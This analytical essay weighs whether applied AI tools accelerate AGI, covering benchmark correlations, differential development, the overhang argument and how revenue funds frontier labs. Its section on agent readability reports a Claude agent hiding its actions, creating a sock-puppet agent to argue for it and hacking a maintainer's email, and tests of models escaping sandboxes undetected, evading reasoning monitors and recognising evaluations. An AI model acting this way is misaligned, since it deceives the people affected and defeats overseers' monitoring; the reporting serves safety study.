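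To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose experience with applied tools accounts for 10% of all progress towards AGI, and there are 100,000 such tools with equal effects. Each tool then accounts for a millionth of the progress and brings AGI about half a minute closer for every year it operates. Suppose also that bringing AGI a year closer raises the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that is about eight million expected deaths, and one tool's share is about eight expected deaths for each year it operates.

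A diagnostic aid used in thousands of clinics might easily save more than eight lives a year, while an app that tidies meeting notes probably wouldn't save any. The result could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and it ignores future generations. But it shows that an effect of half a minute isn't automatically negligible, and that anyone who hopes to outweigh it needs to know what their tool achieves. The commenter suspected that many people who complain about a safety project's side effects really doubt that the project makes anything safer. Builders of applied tools should face the same doubt, because a diagnostic aid that doctors ignore has no benefit to outweigh even a tiny harm.

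### Attempts at measurement

Researchers could measure some of these side effects instead of guessing them. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to check new safety methods against general benchmarks. They also designed an "x-risk sheet", a form that researchers can add to a paper to discuss how the work affects existential risk. The sheet makes authors think about side effects, but the quality of the answers depends on their judgement.

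A later study, by a team that included both of them, tested whether benchmarks for safety really measured something separate from capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 27 base models, which have had only their initial training, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. They used twelve capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve results on which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is this sum:

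w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and they treated anything under 40% as low. For chat models, the correlation was high on two common tests of alignment with human preferences. It was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote between two anonymous models' answers. Both tests correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training, at 79.8% and 61.5%. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" results just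 by training a bigger model.

Ren and colleagues reported that the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. It would be fairer to compare the safety tests with a typical capabilities benchmark's correlation with the combined score. Because that score captures 70.8% of the variation, the typical correlation is about 84%, the square root of 0.708. By this standard, MT-Bench still correlates with the combined score nearly as strongly as a typical capabilities benchmark, but Chatbot Arena does so clearly less strongly.

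The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind today's frontier. It also measured how scores vary between models rather than the effect of a piece of work. If the search service's accuracy closely followed the capabilities score of its underlying model, its makers would know that better models improve the service, but not whether the service improves the models.

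One of its lessons does apply more widely. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be separate from capabilities, and showed that plausible arguments could be made either way. Anyone who answers respondent 6's questions by reasoning alone should expect to get some of them wrong.

### The five tools scored

The table applies respondent 6's questions to the five example tools, and the answers are rough judgements. It omits the tools' effect on how abruptly AGI arrives, because people disagree about whether early investment makes the approach more gradual.

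| Tool | Works on an AGI bottleneck? | Encourages frontier investment or research? | Makes a model understand more? | Helps alignment research? | Who gets the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop-disease classifier | No | Hardly at all | No | No | Farmers |
| Hospital summary tool | No | Slightly | No | No | One hospital |
| Literature search service | No | Yes, through fees | Probably not | Possibly | Paying users |
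| Free agent scaffold | Possibly | Yes | No | Possibly | Everyone |
| Training tasks | Probably | Yes | Yes | Only if designed to | Frontier companies |

The crop-disease classifier is the sort of project respondent 6 had in mind, and its builders can reasonably judge it by what it does for farmers. The hospital tool is nearly as easy a case, since less paperwork for doctors could plausibly outweigh its slight effect on demand.

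Whether the literature search service does more harm than good depends largely on who subscribes. It helps capabilities researchers find papers just as well as it helps the alignment researchers its makers might cite in its defense. Suppose it speeds up both groups' research by a month. By the commenter's figures, the month gained in capabilities does ten times as much harm as the month gained in safety does good, or about three times as much if research accounts for only 30% of what brings AGI closer. So a service sold mainly to AI researchers does more harm than good even by a fairly relaxed critic's estimates. One sold to chemists and doctors avoids most of this problem, though its makers still pay the frontier company.

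The agent scaffold is the hardest to judge. It does not make training more efficient, which was the largest category of bottleneck work that respondent 6 saw in 2022. But if AI is held back mainly by its difficulty with long tasks, then a scaffold that helps with them is bottleneck work, and its programmer would make it available to everyone. However, many programmers write scaffolds and frontier companies have their own, so this one may change little. Respondent 6 advised people whose alignment projects also touched on AGI bottlenecks to discuss them with others before starting, and the programmer would be wise to do the same before releasing the code.

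The firm that sells training tasks has the weakest case. Keeping its product secret from the public does not help, because its customers are the frontier companies. Respondent 6 would probably tell its accountants to find other work, even if they were learning a lot. The firm would have a better case if its tasks rewarded a model for reporting that it could not make the accounts balance, because they would then train honesty as well as accounting.

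## The view that some applications should come sooner

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want certain applied tools to arrive earlier than the market would deliver them. They agree that lost time is harmful, but they think the order in which technologies arrive also matters. A system that detects orders for dangerous DNA is far more useful if it arrives before somebody uses AI to design a virus than if it arrives a year afterwards. Speeding up the right tool may therefore reduce the danger even if it also speeds up AI in general a little.

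### Getting the order right

This view is based on differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose AI will be able to design a dangerous virus in 24 months, but an AI system that screens DNA orders for such designs won't be ready for 27. The world would be exposed for three months. Now suppose a team brings the screening system forward by four months and, as a side effect, the rest of AI by a day. The screening system would then arrive about a month before the danger. If the team had instead sped up all of AI by four months, both dates would have moved equally, and the world would still be exposed for three months.

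More generally, if a project brings a protective tool forward by *a* days and the danger forward by *b* days, the tool's lead grows by *a* − *b* days. But everyone else preparing for the danger, such as a parliament drafting a law or a company building a vaccine factory, loses *b* days. So the project helps overall only if the tool's extra lead is worth more than the time the others lose.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, applied this reasoning to AI products. They published the paper with Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very powerful AI, and picked out three groups of tools:

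- Epistemic tools help people see problems coming and work out what to do. Examples are AI forecasters, fact-checkers and assistants for difficult moral or philosophical questions.
- Coordination tools help groups reach and keep agreements. An AI negotiator could search for a deal that suits many parties without revealing their secrets, and an AI arms inspector could check compliance without leaking what it saw.
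- Risk-targeted tools deal with a particular danger. They include systems that automate AI safety research, strengthen information security or detect a new pandemic early.

They accepted that coordination tools could also do harm. A small clique could use them to take and keep power, and a tool that makes threats more credible could start a race to extort people.

Most applied tools, including the hospital's summary tool and the crop-disease app, are in none of these groups, although Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mentioned that better harvests might indirectly lower existential risk if hunger makes war more likely. The literature search service could fairly be called an epistemic tool. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of the literature search company Elicit, was among the people they thanked for comments. The argument therefore applies to fewer tools than the view that small effects can be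 outweighed. It gives a few builders a positive reason to hurry, but it doesn't justify hurrying for the rest.

### Why not wait for the market?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt agreed that somebody will probably build a valuable tool anyway, and doubted that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. But money and talent are still moving into AI, which suggests that companies haven't yet taken all the good opportunities. They thought a determined team might bring a fashionable product forward by only weeks or a few months, but one that is hard to imagine or hard to sell by many months or even years. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can change which of two capabilities arrives first.

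Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested several ways to make an application arrive sooner. A team can collect specialised data, such as examples of bad decisions for training a tool that helps people avoid them. It can write tests so developers can see how well a system does a task, or build scaffolds that get more out of an existing model. It can also persuade AI companies and governments to devote computing power to a protective use. Some delays have nothing to do with the AI, so a better interface or a trusted brand might help most. They left out learning algorithms and, in most cases, model architectures, because improvements to these are usually too general to favour one application over another.

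The first few methods closely resemble the work that strict critics most want to stop. A firm that writes graded negotiation tasks does the same kind of work as one that writes graded accounting problems, and may sell to the same frontier companies. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt noted that training a model to do well on one test may improve it at other tasks, and they preferred tests with less of this spillover. They thought the protective tool could have a net advantage despite some spillover. That is true as long as a stays well above b, but a firm would find it hard to know b in advance.

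The benefit may also be small. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists ways a project can prove futile. Commercial investors may hold back from an area once charitable money enters it, later AI may make the same work repeatable with almost no effort, and a new generation of models may make a carefully built scaffold useless. Even a brief speed-up can still matter if it comes at a crucial moment.

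Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools straight away, and expected that more than half might do so eventually. They advised others to document their work so that AI could take it over, and to plan for a world in which thinking is abundant. A commenter on the paper thought the right share was closer to 5%. The commenter expected the market to build most epistemic and coordination tools, because politicians and business leaders already want better predictions and companies would pay for help negotiating a merger. The commenter thought most of the useful work was in automating research on AI safety and governance, which companies have less reason to fund. One of the paper's two authors replied that a tool can be worth having sooner even if there is a market for it, and that the leading AI company would also want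 automated safety research, so the commenter's argument applied there too.

### The answer to the worry about acceleration

Forethought divided applications by how close they are to the core of AI progress. An automated negotiation tool is peripheral. According to the appendices, it could shorten AI timelines only by adding to excitement and investment, and lengthen them only by drawing talented people away from other AI work. The net effect would probably be very small compared with the benefit of a well-chosen tool.

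The point about talent is useful, because an engineer who spends three years on treaty verification is not spending them on a frontier company's training methods. But the same is true of an engineer who builds an app for tidying meeting notes, and the effect disappears if the frontier company hires someone equally good. Forethought's list also leaves out the fees that the developer of a negotiation tool pays if the tool runs on a frontier model.

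For applications nearer the core, Forethought proposed weighing the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if nobody built it and AI arrived a little later. Automating one kind of research, for instance, may help people automate another. Forethought counted any resulting speed-up in AI progress as a drawback, but argued that some tools will have benefits that outweigh it, however bad somebody thinks faster progress is.

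That is probably true, but it doesn't identify the tools. The tools that are easiest to excuse, such as automated negotiators, are also the ones the sceptical commenter expected the market to supply. The tool the commenter valued most, an automated safety researcher, is among the most likely to speed up AI in general, because an AI that can design an experiment on deception can probably also design one on training efficiency. If the commenter is right, Forethought's easy answer applies to the less important tools, and builders of the most important one have to make the difficult comparison. Another commenter had a similar worry about tests of what AI can do, which might inform the public but also give companies scores to compete over.

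Forethought argued that speeding up good applications is more cooperative and easier than slowing down bad ones. Hardly anyone objects to a better pandemic alarm, and a team can build a tool without first getting everyone's agreement. But Conjecture's objection to acting without others' consent also applies here, because the people most confident that their tool is protective will decide for everyone, even when they are wrong.

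### The overhang argument

Christiano makes another argument for speeding something up, which applies even if the tool isn't protective. In a 2023 post, he argued for sharing information about what language models can and cannot do. He wrote the post at the request of a team he had helped to start, which tested whether models were becoming dangerous. The information included tests for language model agents, the results, and design details that might slightly improve on the best existing agents. Many effective altruists feared that publishing this information would speed up AI.

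Christiano thought the benefits of publishing results about what models can do were much larger than the harm from any acceleration, and his "wild guess" was five to ten times larger. A developer who underestimates a model takes too few precautions, and governments respond to what they know AI can do. The people pushing AI forward fastest already understand its abilities well, so it is mostly everybody else who learns from published results. He also complained that the shares of faster progress people attribute to new ideas, new researchers, publicity and popular products seem to add up to far more than 100%.

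Christiano had a further reason not to worry about agents in particular, which was that working on them could reduce an overhang, a gap between what existing AI could do and what people have got it to do. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, he argued, a modest investment later could produce a sudden jump in what AI could do. Working on agents early would use up the easy improvements and win back time later (the "clawback"), because progress would be slower when models were more powerful and a sudden jump would be more dangerous.

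Christiano guessed that each day by which better agents sped up AI progress would be offset by half a day of slower progress later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also thought a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, and in many cases much more, because researchers could then study the dangerous systems themselves.

The two guesses can be combined in a simple sum. Let c be the number of days returned later for each day gained now, and r the value of a later day compared with a day now. The speed-up costs one day now and returns c days worth r each, so its net effect, measured in present days, is:

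c × r − 1

With c = 0.5 and r = 2, the result is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the speed-up does neither good nor harm. The table shows the result for other values.

| Days returned (c) | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If r is 2, Christiano's range gives results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 of a day. If none of that time is recovered later, the speed-up loses a full day however valuable later time is. The argument can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on a number that nobody has measured.

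The top row of results is included because Christiano pointed out that c can be negative. If every part of AI moved forward by one day, AGI would arrive one day sooner, so the average c across all parts must be zero. c is positive where investment is low, because investment there can easily grow later and would have filled the gap anyway. It must then be negative for other parts, where a day gained brings AGI forward by more than a day. Christiano put c above zero for software and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. This argument therefore supports a free agent scaffold much more than a product whose revenue ends up paying for new chip factories.

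Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, but he recognised that they would also attract investment to AI as a whole. He strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents as a way of improving safety, because ordinary AI researchers were already looking for the same improvements and an extra person would achieve little. A programmer could use his argument to defend releasing a scaffold, but not to justify starting work on one.

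### Doubts about the clawback

Conjecture's essay listed the wish to avoid overhangs among the "dangerous" arguments for advancing AI. Closing an overhang means getting existing models to do more, which is itself progress in capabilities. The more capable system arrives at once, while the slower progress that is supposed to follow is only a forecast. The overhang might also have lasted. If nobody else would have found a good agent design for five years, publishing one now makes models more dangerous five years sooner.

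Christiano doubted that such ideas stay hidden for long. He wrote that people outside OpenAI had independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. He thought the idea spread slowly partly because few people had access to the model. Conjecture thought chance played a larger role. It replied to a commenter, probably Christiano, that researchers might not have settled on ever larger language models, and that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had drawn attention to that approach when others were possible.

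In the same exchange, the commenter thought faster AI progress had been good for safety until roughly GPT-3 and had probably been harmful since. Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point, but put it at GPT-2 or a similar event. So by 2023 both sides thought further acceleration was probably bad, though the commenter thought it was less bad than it looked.

A researcher from AI Impacts, which studies the history of technological progress, offered some evidence on the clawback. The group had compared two simple models. In one, technology follows a trend that depends only on time, so an unusually large advance today doesn't help predict where things will stand in ten years. The clawback is 1, because slower progress later cancels the whole speed-up. In the other, advances of random size arrive at random times and add up. A large advance then brings every later milestone closer, and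 the clawback is 0.

When AI Impacts looked at past advances in AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. That favours the second model, and if it holds for AI agents, speeding them up loses the full day. But the researcher called the work "super preliminary". The group had little data, hadn't done rigorous statistics and had mostly studied technologies that were still growing exponentially. It also hadn't tested the researcher's favourite model, in which the stock of possible advances is limited and each one found leaves fewer for later. Despite the data, the researcher's best guess was that faster progress now slows progress later.

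### Are agents safer because people can read their steps?

Christiano's other reason for being relaxed about agents was that he thought them "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". The agents of 2023 were scaffolds that passed a job from one model request to the next in ordinary language, so a person could read each step and see what the system was doing. The model chose steps that people would approve of, so Christiano expected it to avoid plans they would find unacceptable. Good scaffolds would also let people reach a given level of usefulness with weaker models, which he thought less likely to be deceptive. He thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend).

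A commenter on the post doubted that agents would keep working in readable steps. Splitting a job into readable pieces hardly improved performance in 2023, and the commenter expected companies to get better results from end-to-end reinforcement learning. End-to-end training rewards only a task's final result, so the model's steps need not be ones a person would choose. The commenter predicted that models would do more of their reasoning internally and that their written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to it. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make only a marginal difference, and that the models would still write steps that at least looked comprehensible.

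Both were partly right. Models kept writing out their reasoning, and people found they could use it for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik, 2025), a paper by a large group of researchers, recommended reading models' written reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity might be fragile. By December 2026, one frontier agent typically checked another's actions and reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

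The institute also found that this kind of checking is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's announcement, that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take about six minutes.

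Those figures affect how much a scaffold reveals. Suppose a job would take a person two hours and consists of similar reasoning. A model that can do six minutes' worth without writing anything down has to write at least 20 times, but one that can do 40 minutes' worth may need to write only three times. The scaffold still shows who asked for what and which tools the model used, but the model can do much more reasoning between readable steps.

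In another test, the institute told models to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

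OpenAI's researchers found part of the cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that models with better initial training reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. The study's measures of how easy models are to monitor were imperfect, but the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. The commenter's prediction has therefore held up better than Christiano's hope.

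Christiano now describes agents very differently. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he discussed a Claude agent that had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during a test by the institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that when people got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked the email of the person who maintained the code. In 2023 Christiano had expected that steps people could understand would also be steps they would approve. Anyone can understand what this agent did, but nobody would have approved it. He also warned that AI systems can notice when somebody is testing them and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

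### When the valuable time has arrived

The overhang argument also depends on when someone makes it. Christiano wanted to save time for when AI would be powerful and each day would matter more. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he told his Toronto audience that an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

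If he is right, a later day is worth little more than a day now, so r is close to 1 and the sum becomes c − 1, which is negative for any clawback below 1. Agents are also no longer neglected, so by Christiano's own reasoning the clawback from improving them should have shrunk. Since the argument only broke even in 2023, a programmer can't rely on it to justify releasing a scaffold today.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Christiano now wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms "right now". He was speaking for himself rather than for the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he had recently joined, and admitted that few people share his view. He argued that if companies can't protect their methods, a rival could steal them and race ahead just when the companies need to slow down for safety. He thought fixing this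 security problem would take months, possibly six to twelve.

His demand concerns training algorithms and does not cover most applied tools. It also strengthens the case for one kind of tool on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's list, because software that helped AI companies secure their systems in three months instead of twelve would provide badly needed protection sooner. But its builders would have to be careful about who else could use it. In the same interview, Patel mentioned researchers who had used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code.

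## Whether spending on applied tools funds frontier research

Most applied tools give frontier companies no new techniques, but many, such as the literature search service, bring them revenue. After covering the cost of answering a tool's queries, the model company can spend the rest on research. Higher sales may also persuade investors that the company is worth more, which would help it raise more money. A strict critic's argument requires at least one of these routes to work, because a tool like the search service otherwise has little connection to the frontier.

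### From a subscriber to a research budget

Suppose a chemist pays the search service $20 a month, and the service spends $5 of it on requests to OpenAI's models and the other $15 on its own staff, servers and marketing. OpenAI pays for the chips and electricity used to answer the requests. The rest of the $5 is its gross profit, and gross profit as a share of revenue is the gross margin. At a gross margin of 33%, OpenAI keeps $1.65 of the chemist's $20.

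*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's 2025 finances from press reports. It puts revenue at $13.1 billion and inference costs at about $8.8 billion, which leaves a margin of about 33% after inference. It puts research and development at $15 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry and has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

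Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion, its inference costs at $2.7 billion and its spending on computing for research at $4.1 billion. The research figure leaves out researchers' pay, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

Both companies have since grown much larger. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. Anthropic took in $17 billion and spent $17.5 billion in the same quarter, according to its share prospectus (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

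| | Revenue | Inference | Gross margin | Research | Operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | $8.8bn | 33% | $15bn | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5bn | $2.7bn | 40% | $4.1bn (computing only) | $9.7bn |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | – | – | – | about $20.9bn |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17bn | – | – | – | $17.5bn |

Anthropic's revenue looks higher relative to OpenAI's than it would if both companies counted sales the same way. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

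The gaps in the table matter because outsiders cannot see exactly how much the companies now spend on research. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors, puts its computing and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion for the third quarter, for training and serving customers combined. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the previous quarter. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If 40% of that goes to inference, the share that Sevilla and colleagues assumed for 2025, about $30 billion is left for research.

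OpenAI has agreed to pass about 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, one of its largest investors, which would cut the 33 cents it keeps from each dollar to 13. Sevilla and colleagues leave this payment out of the gross margin because it divides the profits rather than adding to the cost of running a model. How a tool maker buys access can matter even more. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. A search service that rents an OpenAI model from Microsoft therefore sends OpenAI nothing directly, though Microsoft profits and owns a large stake in OpenAI.

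### A charity with a $100,000 bill

Suppose a charity runs a free search service for doctors and pays a frontier company $100,000 a year for API requests. Anthropic charges $2 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model reads and $10 for every million it writes. At those prices, a question that requires the model to read 50,000 tokens and write 2,000 costs 12 cents, so the charity could answer about 830,000 questions a year.

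If the charity buys from OpenAI at the 2025 gross margin, OpenAI keeps:

$100,000 × 0.33 = $33,000

As a share of OpenAI's 2025 research and development, this is:

$33,000 ÷ $15,000,000,000 = 0.0000022

That is about two millionths, or what OpenAI spent on research every 69 seconds. The same $33,000 is only about one millionth of the $30 billion of research computing in 2026, a smaller share because everyone else's contributions have grown.

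The 33% is an average, and the charity's requests may be more profitable. OpenAI's inference costs include the cost of serving free users, and Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that only about $4.5 billion of the 2025 total went on paying users. An extra paying customer doesn't bring more free users, so the relevant margin could be nearer to 66%, the share of the $13.1 billion in revenue left after subtracting $4.5 billion. At that margin, the charity would contribute $66,000 before Microsoft's share and $46,000 after it.

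The margin could also be lower than average. Anthropic ran short of computing power in the third quarter of 2026 and bought about $5 billion of it on expensive short-term contracts, so it earns less from requests that run on those chips. When a company doesn't have enough chips for both requests and research, requests can also take chips away from research. A reasonable estimate of the charity's direct contribution is $13,000 to $66,000, or one to four millionths of OpenAI's 2025 research spending.

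Customers' spending can support research even when investors pay for the research directly, because a company's money is interchangeable. Sevilla and colleagues found that OpenAI made about $2 billion of gross profit in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, and that staff, marketing and administration for running its products used up nearly all of it. Investors paid for the research, but if customers' money covers the marketing staff, more of the investors' money can go to training. One more customer of the charity's size also needs hardly any extra staff, so the gross margin is a better guide to what that customer adds than profit after all other costs.

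### Tools that pay frontier companies little or nothing

Frontier companies receive no money from the crop-disease classifier or from the hospital's tool, which runs an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. Chip makers do supply frontier companies, but the few graphics cards the hospital needs to produce discharge summaries add very little to chip makers' sales.

A tool maker without its own computers can use an open-weight model through a hosting company. According to Sacra, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and American hosting firms such as Fireworks rent out the newer Kimi K3. A search service that used one of these hosts would pay for chips and the host's profit, but OpenAI and Anthropic would get nothing. It could also send easy questions to an open-weight model and only the hard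 ones to a frontier model. If a tenth of the charity's requests went to the frontier company and all requests cost the same, its $100,000 bill from that company would fall to $10,000.

Customers who can leave also push prices down for everyone else. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. Competition from other frontier companies probably accounts for much of that, but cheap open-weight models give buyers another option.

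Applied tools can still help a model's developer attract investment when their users pay the developer nothing. Z.ai, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, earned $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent $183 million on computing for research, according to Epoch AI. Investors had to cover the difference. A hospital that shows such models to be useful may help a developer like Z.ai raise money. The sums are much smaller than at the American companies, though. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

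The free agent scaffold is misleading in the opposite way. Its programmer pays frontier companies nothing, but its users may pay them a lot, because an agent calls the model many times per job. If 10,000 people each spend $50 a month on requests because the scaffold makes an agent worth running, frontier companies receive $6 million a year, or 60 times the charity's bill. Someone worried about funding frontier research would have to count those requests too, or at least the ones people would not have paid for otherwise.

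### How a sale can bring in investors' money

In 2025 Michael Dickens, a donor to AI safety charities, built a model of the investor route to answer a practical question. If somebody pays for a chatbot subscription, how much would they have to give to AI safety charities to cancel the harm? Whether such offsetting is morally sound is a separate question, but the model gives a way to put numbers on the route. It has four inputs:

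1. The amount by which a dollar of revenue raises an AI company's valuation. Dickens thought the true figure could be close to nothing, because investors are paying for products that don't exist yet. It could also be as much as $36, since Anthropic had just raised money at 36 times its revenue. For a typical start-up the ratio is about 7, which Dickens considered a reasonable middle estimate.
2. The amount a company raises and spends for each dollar of valuation. Dickens put this at 5 to 20 cents.
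3. The total that frontier AI companies spend in a year, which Dickens put at $66 billion for 2026.
4. The total cost of cancelling the harm those companies do. Dickens assumed that the AI safety community was spending $30 million to $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough. Multiplying the ends of these ranges gives $300 million to $10 billion.

Call the inputs v, s, E and C. The donation needed for each dollar of subscription is:

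(v × s ÷ E) × C

Suppose v is 7, s is 10 cents, E is $66 billion and C is $3 billion, all from the middle of their ranges. A dollar of revenue then adds $7 to the valuation, and the company raises and spends an extra 70 cents, which is about a hundred-billionth of the industry's spending. The same fraction of $3 billion is about 3 cents.

Dickens gave the inputs ranges instead of single values and had a program combine them. The median result was $0.06 in donations for each dollar spent, and the mean was $0.87.

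The mean is much higher than the median because the model multiplies uncertain numbers. When several of them are high together, the result is very large, but when they are all low, it can't fall below zero. Suppose nine results out of ten are 6 cents and the tenth is $8. The median is 6 cents, but the mean is about 85 cents, almost all of it from the one large result.

Products of uncertain numbers often roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If Dickens's results do, nine in ten of them lie between about a tenth of a cent and $2.70, and only one in eight is above the mean. By this model, a subscription probably does very little harm, but someone who wants to offset the expected harm should use the mean. Dickens did, and rounded it up to a dollar for every dollar spent on Claude, or $240 a year.

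The $66 billion was probably too low from the start. Dickens listed $63 billion of recent fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and assumed that it was half the industry's total and would last 18 months. Those figures give $84 billion a year.

Actual spending has far exceeded both numbers. OpenAI spent $20.9 billion and Anthropic spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, for a total of $38.4 billion, or about $154 billion a year. The table shows the result of changing only this input. Its last row keeps Dickens's assumption that the companies counted make up half the industry.

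| Yearly spending by AI companies | Median donation per dollar | Mean donation per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $66 billion (Dickens's figure) | $0.06 | $0.87 |
| $154 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $0.026 | $0.37 |
| $307 billion (twice that) | $0.013 | $0.19 |

The table does not show that subscriptions have become less harmful, because it keeps the cost of offsetting the harm fixed while the spending that causes the harm more than doubles. If that cost rises in proportion to spending, the answers are again 6 cents and 87 cents.

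The cost of cancelling the harm is also by far the least known input. Dickens admitted to having no clue what it is, and the top of the stated range is 33 times the bottom. The range assumes that enough money can make AI safe, which Dickens called clearly false. If no amount of money would do it, the model cannot produce an answer.

The first two inputs have held up better. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising more than $81.3 billion according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was then about $80 billion a year, so investors valued the company at about 19 times revenue. It raised 5.4% of its valuation, near the bottom of Dickens's range. Multiplying the two gives about a dollar raised for each dollar of yearly revenue, compared with 70 cents in the worked example.

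Nearly all of the money from the share offering went to the company rather than to earlier investors selling their shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set the price, offered 825 million shares, 801 million of them sold by the company.

If this average applied to the charity, its $100,000 of API spending would help a frontier company raise another $100,000, about three times the direct contribution of $33,000. But the average may not apply, because investors paid $1.5 trillion in the expectation that Anthropic's sales will keep multiplying, and one charity's steady spending is weak evidence of that growth.

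They might still notice the charity, however. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, and that these customers brought in 74% of its revenue. A charity with a $100,000 bill would just qualify as one more member of this group, whose average bill is about $2.2 million.

A tool's success could also improve its model supplier's standing with investors more than the tool developer's. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, and that investors such as Sequoia conclude that most of the value lies with model makers.

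### Whether AI companies are short of money

Both routes depend on a frontier company doing less research if the tool maker didn't pay it, but the company could sell more stock to replace the money. Suppose the charity cancels its contract and the company loses $33,000 of gross profit. If the company replaces 90% of that by selling shares, its research budget falls by only $3,300. If it replaces all of it, its research continues as before and only the existing shareholders lose, because they each own a slightly smaller part of the company.

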